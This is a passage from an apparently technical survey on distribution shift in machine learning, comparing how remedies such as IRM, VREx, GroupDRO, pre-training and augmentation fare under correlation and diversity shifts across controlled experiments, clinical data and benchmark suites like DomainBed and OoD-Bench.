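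VREx extrapolates beyond mixtures of the training environments, but only along the differences between them. Blue digits have zero probability in both environments, so they also have zero probability in any weighted combination of them, even one with negative weights. Two networks could give the same outputs for every red and green digit while one misclassified 25% of the blue digits and the other 75%. Their VREx and IRM penalties would be the same, so no choice of $\beta$ or $\lambda$ would distinguish them. A network that has learned to ignore the difference between red and green won't necessarily ignore blue, just as training on photographs alone doesn't teach a linear model to ignore pencil strokes.

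Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR10 photograph, regardless of class, and made the line brighter at test time to imitate a camera fault. The network's accuracy fell by at least 27%. The line was uncorrelated with the label, so there was no correlation to remove by balancing groups.

These remedies can still help by shifting the model towards features that happen to work in the new conditions. If a network's shape features respond to a blue 7 as they do to a red one, moving weight from colour to shape will improve its accuracy on both. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly suggest that a simple rule that holds in every training environment may also hold outside them. Both cases depend on how the features or the rule extend to unfamiliar inputs, which neither balanced groups nor equal training errors can test.

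## Controlled experiments: one dataset, each shift imposed in turn

If a remedy works on PACS but not on Colored MNIST, the reason could be the kind of shift, but the two datasets also differ in their images, classes and label noise. An experimenter can rule out most of these other explanations by using one dataset in which each image is labeled with several properties, and varying which images go into the training set. The task and test set then stay the same while the shift changes.

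### How to impose a shift

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models on training sets of this kind. They describe an image $x$ by its attributes, such as shape and colour, and write the data distribution as

$$p(\text{attributes}, x) = p(\text{attributes})\; p(x \mid \text{attributes}).$$

Only the first factor differs between training and test. A blue ellipse looks the same in both, but blue ellipses may be more common in one than in the other.

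One of their datasets, dSprites, consists of drawn ellipses, hearts and squares in red, green or blue. The task is to name the shape, and all nine combinations of shape and colour are equally common in the test set. The training set takes one of three forms:

- Spurious correlation: each shape has its own colour, except in $N$ images in which shape and colour are unrelated. $N$ is at least 1, because otherwise nothing would show whether the label refers to shape or colour.
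- Low-data drift: red and green are common, but only $N$ images are blue.
- Unseen values: no image is blue.

Ye and colleagues' formulas, applied to colour, give a correlation shift of about 0.67 for the first training set and a diversity shift of 0.17 for the one without blue. The other score is at or near zero in each case. The diversity score is low because two-thirds of the test images still have colours that appear in training.

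Three more datasets show simple objects under controlled conditions: rendered shapes in a room (Shapes3D), objects on a robotic arm (MPI3D) and toys (SmallNORB). The other two are Camelyon17 and iWildCam, a large set of camera-trap photos. To impose a spurious correlation on Camelyon17, Wiles and colleagues took tissue patches with tumours from some hospitals and patches without tumours from the others. To test unseen values, they held out a hospital. Because the hospital is the nuisance attribute in both cases, any difference in which remedy works is easier to attribute to the type of shift.

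GOOD, which Gui and colleagues published in 2022, applies a similar plan to graphs by cutting the same datasets into covariate and concept splits.

### What helped under each shift

Wiles and colleagues compared 19 methods, including five network architectures, four standard augmentation recipes, IRM, and the feature-matching methods CORAL and DANN. They also tested CycleGAN, a network that learns to change an image's nuisance value, for example by turning a blue heart red. The classifier then trains on the converted images.

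| Imposed shift | Best on average | Also helped |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | CycleGAN | Pre-training on ImageNet; random crops and colour changes |
| Low-data drift | Pre-training on ImageNet | CycleGAN; random crops and colour changes; most domain-generalisation methods |
| Unseen values | Pre-training on ImageNet; random crops and colour changes | DANN; CycleGAN; the other augmentation recipes |

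The baseline in these comparisons already oversampled the rare combinations of label and nuisance value, which made it closer to group reweighting than to plain ERM. The gains under spurious correlation are therefore in addition to those from one of the remedies for that shift. The comparison did not include GroupDRO or VREx.

CycleGAN succeeds under spurious correlation, as the theory of augmentation predicts, because it changes the nuisance value independently of the label. Unlike random crops and colour changes, it requires the nuisance value of every training image to be known.

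Ordinary augmentation also helped under all three shifts. In dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, the nuisance attribute was colour. Random colour changes make colour a poor guide to the label and expose the network to colours missing from the training set, so the same augmentation can address both kinds of shift if it varies the right attribute. The augmentation lowered accuracy on Camelyon17, where colour carries information about the tissue. Under unseen values, inverting the colours helped on dSprites and Shapes3D but hurt performance on MPI3D, SmallNORB and iWildCam.

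The best method also varied by dataset under the same shift. With unseen values, pre-training did best on the four datasets of simple objects. On Camelyon17, augmentation or DANN did better, and on iWildCam two other architectures, a vision transformer and a simple fully connected network, did best.

The results also depended on the choice of label. When Wiles and colleagues reversed the dSprites task, so that networks had to name the colour of an unfamiliar shape, every method was almost perfect. The images and the kind of shift were the same as before, but colour is apparently easier to recognise in a new shape than shape is in a new colour.

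### Pre-training and augmentation in later experiments

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the design with 26 methods and more than 100,000 models. Its controlled datasets were dSprites, Shapes3D, SmallNORB, CelebA and DeepFashion, a collection of clothing photographs. It also tested the methods on three real datasets with their original training and test sets: Camelyon17, iWildCam and fMoW (satellite images from different regions and years).

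The table shows average accuracies in per cent for methods that all use ResNet18, a small image network. RandAugment and AutoAugment are augmentation methods that combine operations such as rotations and colour changes. L2D learns its own augmentations, and PnD is designed to detect and remove spurious correlations.

| Method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pre-trained | Real, from scratch | Real, pre-trained |
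|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 alone | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| RandAugment | 71.5 | 85.3 | 51.9 | 68.3 |
| AutoAugment | 69.7 | 85.9 | 52.2 | 70.3 |
| L2D | 66.4 | 82.6 | 52.7 | 68.2 |
| PnD | 68.2 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 60.3 |
| GroupDRO | 63.3 | 81.2 | 48.2 | 64.4 |
| IRM | 59.8 | 80.3 | 39.5 | 57.9 |

Pre-training had the largest effect, raising ResNet18's accuracy by 19 percentage points on the controlled datasets and by almost 8 on the real ones. Augmentation helped on the controlled datasets with or without pre-training. On the real datasets it helped only pre-trained networks. When networks were trained from scratch, both augmentation recipes did slightly worse there than ResNet18 alone, by about the margin of error. On the controlled datasets, PnD raised accuracy by almost 6 points without pre-training but lowered it by about 4 with pre-training.

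The results for iWildCam and Camelyon17 differed most from those of the earlier study. Wiles and colleagues had found that pre-training was not among the best methods for either dataset on images from new cameras or hospitals. Jeon and colleagues used the same standard splits and found that pre-training raised the accuracy of ResNet50, the network Wiles and colleagues had used on these datasets, from 53.4% to 66.8% on iWildCam and from 75.9% to 86.8% on Camelyon17. One possible reason is that Jeon and colleagues trained for at most 10,000 steps, compared with up to 200,000 in the earlier study, so networks that started from random weights had less time to catch up with pre-trained ones.

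The controlled training sets were also very small. For the spurious correlations, Jeon and colleagues used 1,091 images from dSprites, 227 from CelebA, 97 from DeepFashion and 65 from Shapes3D. A network learning shapes from 65 images will benefit from pre-training whatever the shift is. The 19-point gain therefore comes partly from greater robustness and partly from making up for the lack of data.

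The theory predicts that informative starting weights won't correct a bias that the fine-tuning data determine, so pre-training's benefit under spurious correlation is still relevant to it. In these experiments, only about 1% of the images broke the correlation (about one image in DeepFashion). With so few exceptions, the data barely determine how to weight the label's true cause against the cue, so the starting weights can still influence the result. A weaker correlation with more exceptions would test the theory better.

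### Several shifts at once

Jeon and colleagues used five controlled datasets, each with three nuisance attributes, so they could impose a different shift on each attribute. In dSprites, for example, every shape can have its own object colour while one background colour is missing from training. Each dataset yielded nine training sets with one shift, 18 with two and six with all three, for a total of 165.

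Combinations of shifts were harder than single shifts on average, but their difficulty was not simply the sum of the individual difficulties. To compare the shifts, Jeon and colleagues made the training sets of dSprites and CelebA equal in size and averaged the results over all the methods. Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, followed by unseen values and low-data drift. Spurious correlation alone was harder than the combination of the other two, and adding either of them to it lowered accuracy very little.

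The strengths of the imposed shifts may explain this order. The imposed correlation was close to its maximum, while the missing colour affected only a third of the test images. With three shapes and three colours, a classifier that relies entirely on colour is right about a third of the time on the test set, which is no better than guessing. If one colour is missing from training, a classifier that is perfect on the familiar colours and guesses on the missing one still scores $\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 78\%$. A model already near chance also has little accuracy left to lose when a second shift is added. The experiment therefore doesn't show that correlation shift is harder in general.

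Jeon and colleagues also conclude that methods that help under one shift tend to help under the others, even when designed for only one. If they are right, this would count against the claim that the two kinds of failure need different remedies.

The conclusion is based on changes in accuracy relative to ResNet18, but augmentation raised accuracy even when the training set had no shift. A method that makes better use of a few hundred images will look helpful under every shift without addressing any of them specifically. A fairer test would subtract the gain without a shift from the gain under each shift. The specialised methods provide little evidence about transfer because several of them hardly helped. On the controlled datasets, GroupDRO was within a point of ResNet18, and IRM was below it. L2D and PnD are better evidence for the conclusion, since both, when trained from scratch, gained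 several points in averages that include all the shifts and their combinations.

### When the cue itself changes

A correlation can also become less harmful when another shift accompanies it. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues showed this in *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) by adding a coloured square to the edge of every training image. In the first of their three experiments, they made nine two-class problems from ImageNet, such as mammals against domestic dogs. The square's colour agreed with the class in 52% to 80% of the training images, depending on the training set.

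They created diversity shift by choosing different kinds of object for training and testing. If flowers were one of the classes, for example, the training set could contain orchids, poppies and roses and the test set sunflowers and tulips. They then measured how steeply performance changed as colour became a better predictor of class in the training set. A slope near zero means the strength of the training correlation made little difference. The table gives the absolute values of the slopes.

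| Squares in the test images | Familiar kinds of object | New kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Same colours, paired with the same classes | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| Same colours, paired differently | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| No squares | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| New colours | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that diversity shift weakens a network's reliance on a spurious cue. They had expected the opposite, reasoning that a network that doesn't recognise the object would rely more on the square.

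The size of the effect depends on whether the colours or the objects are new. If the squares change to unfamiliar colours, the slope falls from 1.22 to 0.14, so the harm from the correlation almost disappears. Introducing blue digits had a similar effect in the earlier three-colour example. If the objects are new and the squares keep their old colours, the slope falls only to 1.10. The published slopes have no error bars.

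The smaller effect may not mean that the networks relied less on the colour. Bissoto and colleagues measured performance by how well a network's scores separate the two classes. Suppose the object moves the average scores of the classes 2 units apart, and the colour of the square widens or narrows that gap by 1 unit. If the scores within each class have a spread of 1 unit, the classes are 3 spreads apart when the colour helps and 1 spread apart when it misleads. If unfamiliar objects double the spread, those separations fall to 1.5 and 0.5. The slope would then be lower, although the square affects each score as much as before.

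Their other two experiments used skin images. In one, they added the squares to HAM10000, a collection of dermatoscope pictures, and trained networks to tell melanoma from benign lesions. They tested the networks on pictures from other hospitals and from ordinary cameras. In the other, they reused published results on real artefacts, such as rulers, ink markings and dark corners, which an earlier study had deliberately made more or less predictive of the diagnosis. The slopes in the table come only from the ImageNet experiment, but two findings held in all three experiments.

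Performance began to depend on the cue when the cue was only slightly more reliable than chance, and the dependence grew steadily as the cue became more reliable. An audit that looks only for strong correlations could therefore miss cues that a network uses. Performance stayed almost constant when the cue was absent or unfamiliar, so a network can use a cue and still learn the core features. This supports the main assumption of last-layer retraining. However, the squares were wrong in at least 20% of the training images in the ImageNet experiment, so the networks could reduce their training error by learning other features. The cues in Waterbirds and CelebA are much more reliable, so a network could do well in training with weaker core features.

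### Artificial correlations in clinical data

Experiments on drawn shapes and coloured squares don't show whether the remedies work on data that people need to classify. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) added artificial correlations to the records of 30,680 intensive-care patients in the United States. The task was to predict from the first 48 hours whether a patient would die in hospital. They trained models on patients from three regions and tested them on patients from the South.

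The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before any shift was imposed, ERM scored 0.879 in the South, slightly higher than the 0.852 of a model trained on patients from the South. The original data therefore contained no harmful shift, and any later drop in score must come from the imposed one.

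One experiment gave the model an extra input: a copy of the outcome with some entries reversed. The share of reversed entries differed between the training regions and was 90% at test time. Another experiment removed records so that gender predicted death in training. Among the remaining patients in the Midwest, for example, which was a training region, 80% of men and 5% of women had died, compared with 10% of men and 50% of women in the test region. The results below are for models chosen by their performance on held-out patients from the training regions.

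| Imposed correlation | ERM | GroupDRO | IRM | VREx | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy reversed for 0%, 10% and 20% in training | 0.305 | 0.317 | 0.347 | 0.349 | 0.359 |
| Copy reversed for 20%, 30% and 40% | 0.694 | 0.660 | 0.704 | 0.702 | 0.709 |
| Copy reversed for 40%, 50% and 60% | 0.865 | 0.845 | 0.862 | 0.871 | 0.872 |
| Gender, not given to the model | 0.766 | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.757 | 0.771 |
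| Gender, given to the model | 0.652 | 0.657 | 0.648 | 0.654 | 0.654 |

Zhang and colleagues found significant gains over ERM only when the correlation was extreme. Even then, the highest score for the top row's setting was only 0.400, from a method not shown in the table. Their GroupDRO uses *regions* as groups, so it favours the cue for the same reason that GroupDRO over environments does on Colored MNIST.

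The table gives little sign that the remedies specialise. CORAL, a feature-matching method, did at least as well as IRM and VREx in the first three rows, although those two methods target unstable correlations. But CORAL could detect the cue in this experiment because the cue's frequency varied with the reversal rate. If 11.5% of patients die in every region, reversing 0%, 10% and 20% of the copy's entries makes it positive for 11.5%, 19% and 27% of patients. Matching the feature distributions therefore discourages using the copy, but it does not discourage using colour in Colored MNIST.

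The choice of validation data had a larger effect than the choice of method. When Zhang and colleagues selected models on a separate group of hospitals, where the copy was reversed half the time, ERM's score in the top row rose from 0.305 to 0.678. No method in the original comparison gained more than 0.1 over ERM. A developer can select models this way only if they already have data in which the cue is less reliable than in training.

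Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods on a real shift by training on chest X-rays from American hospitals and testing on a dataset from abroad. For pneumonia, ERM scored 0.718, while a model trained on the foreign data scored 0.841. CORAL scored 0.756, but its gain over ERM was smaller than the 0.053 by which ERM's results varied between repetitions. When the models had to predict eight findings together, CORAL scored 0.855, slightly below ERM's 0.862. Zhang and colleagues suggest that real cues are more subtle and numerous than a single added input, and that a few hospitals may not vary enough to reveal them.

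### Holes in tabular data

*Rethinking GA2Ms*, a more recent study, imposes only diversity shift, on tables of numbers. It compares two models built on different assumptions about unfamiliar inputs. LightGBM combines many decision trees, each dividing the inputs into boxes and predicting a constant in each box. CoGA2M, the paper's own model, adds up smooth curves for single inputs and smooth surfaces for pairs of inputs.

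To create a shift, a search algorithm cut a connected region out of the middle of each dataset and used it as the test set. The algorithm moved the region to make it as hard as possible for a simple model trained on the remaining data. This produced usable splits for 40 datasets. The final comparison excluded those on which both models failed or both were almost perfect, leaving 22.

The comparison uses $R^2$, the share of variation in the target that a model explains, which is negative if the model does worse than always predicting the average. $R^2$ fell by 0.247 less on average for CoGA2M than for LightGBM between the ordinary test set and the cut-out region (95% confidence interval 0.048 to 0.488). Two datasets, on laptop prices and treasury data, account for 62% of the total difference, and without them the average difference is 0.10. The direction of the result is more reliable than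 its size, since CoGA2M had the smaller drop on 18 of the 22 datasets.

The smooth model probably benefits from the shape of the gap. Suppose the training data contain no houses of both medium size and medium age. They can still contain medium-sized houses that are old or new, and medium-aged houses that are small or large, so only the combination is unseen. A model that estimates separate effects for size and age can combine them in the gap, while a decision tree can only repeat its predictions from the gap's edges. Pencil strokes in a test set of sketches are a harder problem, because a training set of photographs has no examples on either side of them to interpolate between.

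The search could also have favoured CoGA2M. For 28 of the 40 datasets, it looked for regions where a nearest-neighbour model failed. That model predicts from the most similar training examples and, like the decision trees in LightGBM, can't continue a trend across a gap, so regions that are hard for it are likely to be hard for LightGBM too. The study has no correlation splits, so it can't show whether the same smoothness would help or harm when a cue's relation to the target changes.

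### Limits of imposed shifts

All of these designs need a list of the attributes that matter, or at least one cue that the experimenter controls. The image studies by Wiles, Jeon and their colleagues also need enough examples of every combination of attributes to make the attributes independent in the test set. This is easy for drawn shapes but hard for photographs. iWildCam, as Wiles and colleagues set it up, has 186 labels and 324 locations, or 60,264 possible combinations, but many animals never appear at many locations. For CelebA, Jeon and colleagues used only hair colour, smiling and straight hair as nuisance attributes for predicting gender, because other attributes had too few examples.

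Balancing the chosen attributes does not balance the others. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a gender classifier whose training set contains mostly older women and younger men. The experimenter intends to correlate gender only with age, but skin tone may also differ between the two groups. Any loss of accuracy could then come partly from an unintended shift in skin tone.

Bissoto and colleagues explain that removing this doubt for skin images would require new photographs of the same patients with and without artefacts such as rulers, and photographs from other hospitals that either kept or changed the original procedure. Developers usually have only the images that hospitals happened to take. Wiles and colleagues found no way to choose the best method from such a dataset alone, and note that it is often unclear which shift a given application will face.

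## Benchmark suites: the same methods scored under both shifts

A benchmark suite runs many methods on many datasets with the same code. If the two shifts need different remedies, the methods that do well on PACS should not be the ones that do well on Colored MNIST. Suites mostly use existing datasets instead of imposing each shift on one dataset, which makes them more realistic than controlled experiments but harder to interpret. A method's results on two datasets can differ because of the shift, but also because of the images, the number of classes or how researchers chose the final model.

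### DomainBed and its strong baseline

Results in domain generalisation used to be hard to compare because papers used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, described in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, to standardise these choices. The first release had nine algorithms and seven datasets: Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST (digits turned by up to 75 degrees), PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. For each algorithm and test domain, they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, so that the error bars would include the randomness of the hyperparameter search. In all, they trained 45,900 networks.

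Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version of ERM averaged 85.7% on PACS, 77.4% on VLCS and 67.5% on OfficeHome, compared with 84.5%, 75.9% and 65.5% for the best published results they list. Part of this lead probably comes from the network, because they used ResNet-50, while most earlier work on PACS and VLCS used the smaller ResNet-18. Comparing methods run in the same code is fairer. In the conference version of their paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) report that no algorithm in DomainBed beat ERM by more than one percentage point.

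However, DomainBed's ERM baseline for photographs fine-tunes a pre-trained network on images with random crops, flips and colour changes. It therefore already includes pre-training and augmentation, which were among the most reliable remedies in the controlled experiments. DomainBed shows that the specialised methods add little to these two, which doesn't mean that ordinary training copes well with new domains.

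Another explanation for the small differences, from Ye and colleagues, is that DomainBed mixes two kinds of problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had noted that Colored MNIST is their only dataset in which the domain affects the relation between image and label. A gain of 7 points on Colored MNIST alone raises the average over seven datasets by 1 point.

DomainBed also reduces the effect of the shift in Colored MNIST by holding out each of the three environments in turn and averaging the results. A colour rule learned from the two usual training environments scores 10% on the reversed one. But when the environment with 80% agreement is held out, the training environments have 90% and 10% agreement. Colour is then useless on average, so a model that minimises training error will use shape and score 75%. The same happens when the environment with 90% agreement is held out. A model with no protection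 against spurious correlations therefore averages about $(10 + 75 + 75)/3 \approx 53\%$, a mediocre score that obscures the 10% on the reversed environment.

### The crossover in OoD-Bench

Ye and colleagues modified DomainBed's code and tested ERM and 15 other algorithms on seven datasets. They had estimated that four of these have mainly diversity shift and three have mainly correlation shift. They used a pre-trained ResNet-18 for most datasets. For NICO they trained it from scratch, because NICO's classes overlap with those of ImageNet, and for Colored MNIST they used a small two-layer network. Unlike DomainBed, they used the reversed environment of Colored MNIST as the only test set. Each accuracy is the mean of three searches over 20 random settings.

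Eight of the algorithms have not appeared earlier in this report. RSC suppresses the features a network relies on most, so that it has to learn others. SagNet trains a network to ignore image style. IGA and ANDMask favour training steps that are consistent across environments, while MLDG and ARM simulate adaptation to a new domain during training. ERDG adds an entropy term to feature matching, and MTL gives the classifier a summary of each example's domain.

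On each dataset, a method scores +1 if its accuracy exceeds ERM's by more than ERM's standard error, −1 if it falls below by more than that, and 0 otherwise. A method's score for a group of datasets is the sum of its scores on them.

| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 | Diversity score | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Correlation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
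| RSC | 82.8 | 62.9 | 43.6 | 94.9 | +2 | 28.6 | 85.9 | 74.3 | −1 |
| MMD | 81.7 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.9 | +2 | 50.7 | 86.0 | 68.9 | −1 |
| SagNet | 81.6 | 62.7 | 42.3 | 95.0 | +1 | 30.5 | 85.8 | 69.8 | −2 |
| ERM | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 94.7 | 0 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 | 0 |
| IGA | 80.9 | 63.6 | 41.3 | 95.1 | 0 | 29.7 | 86.2 | 71.0 | −1 |
| CORAL | 81.6 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.2 | 0 | 30.0 | 86.3 | 70.8 | −1 |
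| IRM | 81.1 | 63.0 | 42.0 | 95.0 | −1 | 60.2 | 85.4 | 73.3 | 0 |
| VREx | 81.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 94.1 | −1 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | 80.4 | 63.2 | 36.8 | 95.2 | −1 | 32.5 | 87.5 | 71.0 | +1 |
| ERDG | 80.5 | 63.0 | 41.3 | 95.5 | −2 | 31.6 | 84.5 | 72.7 | 0 |
| DANN | 81.1 | 62.9 | 39.5 | 94.9 | −2 | 24.5 | 86.0 | 69.4 | −3 |
| MTL | 81.2 | 62.9 | 38.9 | 95.0 | −2 | 29.3 | 87.0 | 70.6 | 0 |
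| Mixup | 79.8 | 63.3 | 39.8 | 94.6 | −2 | 27.6 | 87.5 | 72.5 | −1 |
| ANDMask | 79.5 | 62.0 | 39.8 | 95.3 | −2 | 27.2 | 86.2 | 71.2 | −2 |
| ARM | 81.0 | 63.2 | 39.4 | 93.5 | −3 | 34.6 | 86.6 | 67.3 | 0 |
| MLDG | 73.0 | 52.4 | 27.4 | 91.2 | −4 | 32.7 | 85.4 | 66.6 | −1 |
| *ERM's standard error* | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.6 | |

RSC, MMD and SagNet score above ERM on the diversity datasets and below it on the correlation datasets. VREx and GroupDRO do the reverse. No method scores above ERM in both groups, and Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should test new methods on both kinds of dataset. They leave open whether any method could do well under both shifts and warn that the scores indicate only relative robustness, not that one method is definitely better than another.

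### How much of the crossover is real

The positive scores of VREx and GroupDRO come only from Colored MNIST. On CelebA and NICO, both are within ERM's standard error. Only RSC beats ERM by more than that margin on either dataset, and it does so on NICO, although it is supposed to be one of the winners under diversity shift. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) describes a similar pattern across the field, where most methods beat ERM on toy problems such as Colored MNIST but not significantly on realistic ones.

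Even on Colored MNIST, GroupDRO's point means little. It scored 32.5% on a task with two labels, where guessing would give 50%, and earned +1 because ERM did slightly worse. ARM, ERDG and MLDG also earned a point with accuracies below 35%. GroupDRO was unlikely to do well here because OoD-Bench builds on DomainBed's version, which uses whole domains as groups, and this doesn't stop a model from relying on colour. OoD-Bench therefore provides little evidence about how GroupDRO performs with group labels.

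The problem on the diversity side is that ERM's three repeats on PACS happened to give almost the same result, so its standard error is 0.0 and 81.6% counts as a win over its 81.5%. Seven of the other 15 methods have a standard error of 0.4 on PACS. If ERM's were also 0.4, SagNet's score would fall to 0 and MMD's to +1. RSC's lead over ERM on PACS would still count, but RSC clears the margin on Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 by only 0.1 points each.

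The rule is generally lenient because it ignores the noise in the other method's result. If two methods were equally good and equally noisy, their averages over three repeats would differ by more than one standard error about half the time.

The score also ignores the size of a difference. MMD earned three points for gains of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points and lost only one for a drop of 4.3 on Terra Incognita. It averages 69.7% on the diversity datasets, below ERM's 70.5%, and 68.5% on the correlation datasets, above ERM's 63.1%. The higher correlation average is due to its 50.7% on Colored MNIST. MMD's averages therefore cross over in the opposite direction from its scores.

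The main negative result still holds after this change, because no method has a higher average than ERM in both groups. IRM and VREx gained 30 and 26 points on Colored MNIST, which is far too much to be noise, and neither gained anything comparable on a diversity dataset. This is good evidence that a remedy for a strong, reversed cue need not help with new styles. There is much weaker evidence that a remedy for new styles need not help with a strong, reversed cue.

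Across the 15 methods other than ERM, the correlation between diversity-shift scores and correlation-shift scores is only about −0.1, and with so few methods the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.4. Success under one shift doesn't seem to carry over to the other, but the scores don't show a trade-off either, since that would require methods that score high under one shift to tend to score low under the other.

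Ye and colleagues also ran a small experiment on ImageNet-V2, which they had estimated to have mostly correlation shift. They trained on ImageNet and compared ERM with CORAL, SagNet and RSC, the three methods they thought didn't need several training domains. ERM scored 32.4%, CORAL 31.9%, SagNet 31.0% and RSC 28.3%. As they expected, the three methods ranked in the reverse of their order on the diversity datasets.

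But three methods fall into any given order one time in six by chance, and the experiment didn't include any remedy for correlation shift. The estimate that ImageNet-V2 shows correlation shift is doubtful. It is unclear what CORAL did, because its usual penalty compares training domains and there was only one. If the penalty was inactive, the half-point gap between CORAL and ERM is noise. RSC's 4-point drop is harder to dismiss, but it could mean that suppressing features hurts when there are 1,000 classes to tell apart.

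### Do datasets with the same shift agree?

If the kind of shift explains which methods work, the same methods should do well on any two datasets with the same kind of shift. As a rough check, we can use the results in OoD-Bench to correlate the accuracies of 14 methods on each such pair of datasets. This leaves out ERM, and also MLDG, which came last on all four diversity datasets and would dominate any comparison. The six correlations between diversity datasets range from −0.43 to 0.38 and average about zero. The three between correlation datasets range from −0.19 to 0.08.

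A method's rank on one dataset is a poor guide to its rank on another, even when both datasets show the same shift. Noise explains some of this, since many methods' scores differ by no more than their error bars, and random errors would hide real agreement between the rankings. But the same noise affects comparisons between datasets with different shifts, so a lack of agreement there is weak evidence that the shifts need different remedies.

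*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a larger study of spurious correlations, found similar disagreement. It compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and health data, and trained more than 10,000 models. The algorithms improved accuracy on neglected groups under some types of subpopulation shift but not others. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) took the worst-group accuracies from this study and measured how they correlated between datasets. Accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA, two of the most popular tests, were only mildly correlated. Those on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated, so methods that did well on one tended to do badly on the other.

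The spread between methods was about the same on both datasets, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so the reason isn't that every method is already near the ceiling on one of them. However, the average worst-group accuracy was 78.4% on Waterbirds and only 37.8% on NICO++. Giving more weight to a few unusual examples may help when the network can already recognise the object, and have no effect or do harm when it can't. This explanation is speculative, but it suggests that "correlation shift" is too broad a label to choose a method by.

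### How researchers choose the final model

Most methods have settings, such as the strength of a penalty, and someone has to choose among the resulting models. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that this choice is part of the method, and that a method without a rule for it is incomplete. They compare three rules:

- Training-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training domains. It assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
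- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains on all but one of the training domains, tests on the remaining one, and repeats this for each domain. It assumes that the new domain will differ from the training domains about as much as they differ from one another.
- Test-domain validation uses held-out examples from the test domain itself. A developer facing an unknown domain can't do this, so they don't consider it a valid way to compare methods. They limit it to one look at the test data for each of the 20 settings.

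Under diversity shift, accuracy on held-out photographs is weak evidence of which of two models will do better on sketches. Validation on held-out training data can even favour the model that does worse at test time when the shift is in correlation. On Colored MNIST, colour predicts the held-out training labels better than shape does, so training-domain validation picks a model that uses colour. Leaving one domain out doesn't fix this with the usual training environments, because a colour rule learned where colour and label agree 90% of the time still scores 80% in the other environment, five points more than shape.

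Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, show how much the rule can matter. They report results for their own method, POGM, under two of the rules with one of its main settings held fixed:

| Rule | Colored MNIST | Rotated MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-domain validation | 64.7 | 97.8 | 80.5 | 87.8 | 68.6 | 53.9 | 40.0 |
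| Training-domain validation | 51.4 | 97.7 | 79.4 | 85.8 | 67.8 | 46.5 | 40.0 |
| Difference | 13.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 7.4 | 0.0 |

The largest difference is on Colored MNIST, as expected, but scores on Terra Incognita also drop by more than 7 points. Both differences are larger than most of the gaps between methods in OoD-Bench. They are somewhat inflated, because the best of 20 models on test-like data owes part of its score to luck.

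Ye and colleagues used different model selection rules for different datasets. They used test-domain validation for Colored MNIST and CelebA, because held-out training data would favour models that rely on the spurious cue. They used training-domain validation for PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, following earlier work. For Camelyon17 and NICO, they used validation data that resembled neither the training set nor the test set. These choices are reasonable for each dataset, but they mean that the correlation-shift and diversity-shift groups differ in selection rule as well as in shift.

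This probably matters a lot for IRM, whose improvement to 60.2% on Colored MNIST is the largest in OoD-Bench. When Ramé and colleagues chose settings on held-out training data, IRM did no better than ERM. The gain seems to depend on having data for choosing settings in which the cue is already unreliable.

Camelyon17 (diversity shift) and NICO (correlation shift) are the only pair of datasets from different groups that share a model-selection rule. RSC beat ERM by more than its standard error on both, while ARM and MLDG scored below ERM on both. MMD, SagNet and DANN scored above ERM on Camelyon17 and below it on NICO. This fits the pattern of methods helping under one shift and hurting under the other, but these three methods' gains on Camelyon17 were at most 0.3 points.

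Users rarely have labelled data from the future test domain, but they can validate on a substitute. If they expect a new hospital or drawing style and have data from several, the natural choice is to hold out one at a time. If they are worried about a known cue, a small sample in which the cue doesn't predict the label is far more useful. OoD-Bench's validation set for NICO, for example, has only 400 photographs, 50 for each combination of class and context. A model that used only the context would score 50% on it, however well it did in training.

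Yang and colleagues found that choosing the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class works surprisingly well, even without group labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 validation pictures show cows, and 40 of those cows are on beaches. A model that relies on the background might get 60% of the cows and 95% of the other animals right, or 91.5% overall, while a model that relies on shape gets 88% of both. The rule would choose the shape model, by 88% to 60%, even though its overall accuracy is lower. This depends on the cue harming one class more than the others. On Colored MNIST, colour misleads equally often for both labels, so the rule would still choose the model that uses colour.

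Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit Krueger and colleagues with another suggestion, which is to tune a method on a different dataset whose test domains are available and then keep the settings. This works only if the two datasets are related, and the disagreements between benchmarks above are a reason not to assume that they are.

### What other suites cover

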